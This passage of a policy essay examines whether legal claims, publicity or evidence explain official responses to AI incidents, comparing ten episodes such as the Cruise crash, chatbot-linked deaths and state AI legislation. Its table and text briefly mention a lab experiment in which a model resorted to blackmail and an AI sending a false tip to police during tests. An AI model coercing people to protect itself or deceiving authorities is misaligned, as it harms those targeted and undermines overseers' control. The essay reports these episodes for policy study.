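Some harms lead to legal action without much publicity. Sergio Ramirez's embarrassment at a car dealership was not a national scandal, but his case against TransUnion reached the Supreme Court, helped by a class of more than 8,000 people whose combined claims made it worth a lawyer's time. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,060 incidents from another public database. It found legal action in 176 of them but public outcry in only 95, so at least 81 led to legal action without a recorded outcry. This supports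 the legal explanation, although every incident had attracted enough attention to get into the database.

Waymo's recalls followed incidents that hurt nobody, as the legal explanation predicts, but the authorities treated Waymo much more gently than Cruise. Evidence alone would not justify such a large difference, because a system that narrowly misses a pedestrian may have the same flaw as one that hits her. Deaths can also stop a company before any court acts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

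### Ten episodes compared

The ten episodes below vary in who was hurt and which legal channels were open. The publicity ratings are rough judgments. Delays are measured from the event, or from the first public disclosure for studies, documents and the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Episode | Injured party | Legal channel open | Publicity | First notable action | Delay | Explanation it best supports |
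|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | A pedestrian | Damages suit, recall, permit suspension | High | California suspended Cruise's permits | 3 weeks | Sympathy, events or evidence |
| Waymo taxi hits a pole, May 2024 | None | Recall | Low | Waymo recalled 672 vehicles | About 3 weeks | Law |
| Adam Raine's death, April 2025 | A teenager and his family | Damages suit | High once his parents sued | His parents sued OpenAI | 4 months | Law, sympathy or organised interests |
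| Workado's accuracy claim, April 2025 | None identified | Deception case | Low | The FTC brought a case | Unclear | Law |
| Blackmail experiment, May 2025 | None | FTC inquiry or legislation, but no damages suit | High | A California committee cited it | 4 months | Sympathy, events or evidence |
| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | No identified child | Consumer-protection case or Senate inquiry | High | A senator opened an investigation | 1 day | Evidence |
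| Kumma the teddy bear, November 2025 | None identified | Consumer-protection case | High | FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys | Days | Evidence |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, February 2026 | Eight people killed and dozens injured | Damages suit, though OpenAI disputes its duty | Very high | Families sued OpenAI | 11 weeks | All five |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | A company | State consumer-protection suit; damages uncertain | High | Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to keep evidence | 18 days | Events or evidence |
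| False tip to Philadelphia police, July 2026 | The police, slightly | None obvious | Moderate | Anthropic suspended live internet access in its tests | About 3 months | None in particular |

Comparing similar episodes is more useful than counting how often each explanation appears in the last column. The Cruise crash and the Waymo collision fell under the same recall law, but only Cruise lost its permits. California could suspend permits for unsafe vehicles even if no one had been injured, so the legal requirement does not explain the difference. The injury might explain it, but so might the accusation that Cruise had misled officials.

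Kumma and the blackmail experiment are also worth comparing because neither test had an identified victim. The test of the bear was much closer to ordinary use, which supports the explanation based on evidence. Sympathy for an imagined victim may also have contributed to the response, since parents can picture their own child with the bear. Withdrawing a $99 toy also costs a company far less than withdrawing its best model. Anthropic did eventually act on its own result by changing how it trained later models.

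The FTC could act on the Workado test because the result contradicted an advertisement, whereas Anthropic's blackmail rate contradicted no comparable claim. The law made a difference between these two cases because it required a false statement, not because it required a victim.

Ten episodes cannot settle the question, especially since the sample includes only those documented well enough to compare. It leaves out mishaps that prompted no response and the many laboratory findings that nobody outside the field noticed. A comparison of all chatbot deaths with all safety tests might show a much weaker contrast.

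Larger databases have more cases but a similar bias. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified responses in 6,893 incident entries from three databases. In each database, 77% to 81% of entries included at least one response, such as a lawsuit, restriction, payment or denial. But each entry rests on a single media article, and a lawsuit gives journalists a reason to write one. Coverage can also rise while harm falls. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* shows an increase in reported incidents when California suspended Cruise, because journalists wrote so much about the suspension, although official records show that Cruise's collisions fell almost to zero.

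### The test of the legislatures

Legislatures offer the best test of how much the law explains, because they can act before anyone has been harmed. If the legal requirement of harm were the whole explanation, legislatures would respond to alarming demonstrations much as they respond to deaths.

California provides a nearly direct comparison, because the same legislature passed SB 53 and the companion chatbot law, and Governor Newsom signed them two weeks apart in autumn 2025. Only the chatbot law, which followed the deaths of teenagers, lets injured people sue. But the laws also cover different companies and dangers, and it is easier to design a damages claim for a harmed child than for a catastrophe that has not happened.

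Other states have made similar choices. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* lists chatbots, health care and measures to protect innovation among the most common subjects of AI laws that states enacted in 2025. The attention to chatbots fits the idea that deaths prompt legislation. But IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* found that Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah had introduced bills on catastrophic risks, following California and New York. One Massachusetts bill reproduced the text California had adopted. None of these states needed a catastrophe of its own before introducing a bill, because legislators could copy another state's text.

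Bills are easier to introduce than to pass. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 AI bills in the 2023–24 Congress, but by July 2026 Congress still had not passed a law comparable to SB 53. Dickinson thinks legislators act too soon, in a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation that he traces from the printing press to ChatGPT. If he is right, fear of a new technology can lead to laws before the technology has harmed many people. His examples suggest that politicians don't always wait for a disaster, but they don't show how often fear leads to no law.

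Party politics and local conditions also matter. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* lists Democratic-leaning states with younger populations as one group that introduces many AI bills. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* that richer states see a larger share of their AI bills fail. States with highly educated populations tend to propose more ambitious and technical bills, which split the groups whose support is needed to pass them. That may help explain why bills based on complicated laboratory findings struggle, though the study did not test this directly.

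Bipartisan support for AI laws is fairly limited. Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) reports that 32% of the AI laws enacted in 2025 had sponsors from both parties, as did 31% of those enacted in 2026. But lawmakers in both parties are increasingly taking up the same subjects. Schiff and Schiff, in *How new issues become polarized*, ask whether AI policy, which looked bipartisan at first, will become more partisan. A child's death may be one of the few things that persuade both parties to act, but none of these studies separates the effect of having a victim from the effect of the subject.

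Legislators can also believe a warning and still do little. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Sam Altman told senators that he feared his industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Neither was willing to consider slowing AI development. An executive from the chipmaker NVIDIA argued that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". If legislators think they cannot stop a technology, better evidence of danger will not change much, and neither will allowing more people to sue.

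Incidents with real victims usually don't lead to a new law either. In Xiao and colleagues' data, only 79 of the 1,060 incidents, about 7%, led to any change in law or policy. Governments took part in 54 of those cases, and some of the changes were companies revising their own rules. Affected users started many of the lawsuits but were rarely among those who brought about these changes. The figures are approximate because a language model sorted the incidents, and it matched human judgments about the type of response 87% of the time.

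No similar count appears to exist for laboratory demonstrations. If 5% of important demonstrations influenced a law, they would do so about as often as real mishaps. The contrast between the two may therefore come largely from a few famous deaths, rather than from a general rule that mishaps lead to legislation.

### How the causes feed each other

Adam Raine died in April 2025, but the public learned about his death only when his parents sued in August. The FTC sent its orders to chatbot companies the next month, his father testified before a Senate committee, and California had a companion chatbot law by October. His death led to none of this until the lawsuit made it news, and the news may also have helped other families realise that they might have a claim.

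State officials then built on the private cases. Garcia's suit prompted investigations of Character Technologies, and Iowa's petition against OpenAI cites earlier lawsuits. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks that even if Florida loses, its suit will give other plaintiffs a model and show legislators which problems might need a statute.

Lawsuits can also improve the evidence. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* compares the chatbot cases with the states' suits against tobacco companies in the 1990s. According to the article, people already knew that smoking was dangerous, and the suits succeeded by showing that the companies had known about the risks and hidden them. Discovery could similarly turn a neglected test result into important evidence against an AI company.

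The process can start without an injured plaintiff. Hugging Face's announcement led attorneys general to investigate, and their demands and lawsuits produced more coverage. Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies because a chatbot had allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist, and a state can normally stop someone from practising medicine without a licence even if no patient was injured. But a staged demonstration cannot combine sympathy, a legal claim and a lawyer's interest the way a bereaved family's case can.

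This makes it impossible to give the law a fixed share of the credit. Suppose, for illustration, that an alarming AI episode has a 5% chance of leading to major action with neither publicity nor a legal claim, a 10% chance with either one alone, and a 40% chance with both.

| | No legal claim | Legal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Little publicity | 5% | 10% |
| Wide publicity | 10% | 40% |

A legal claim adds 5 percentage points when an episode is obscure and 30 when it is famous. Publicity likewise adds 5 points without a claim and 30 with one. Someone who studied only famous cases would therefore credit the law with nearly all the difference, while someone who studied only cases with a valid claim would credit publicity. If the real numbers are similar, a statute letting customers sue over a dangerous defect would have little effect after an obscure test result, but could have much more after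 a demonstration as widely reported as the blackmail experiment.
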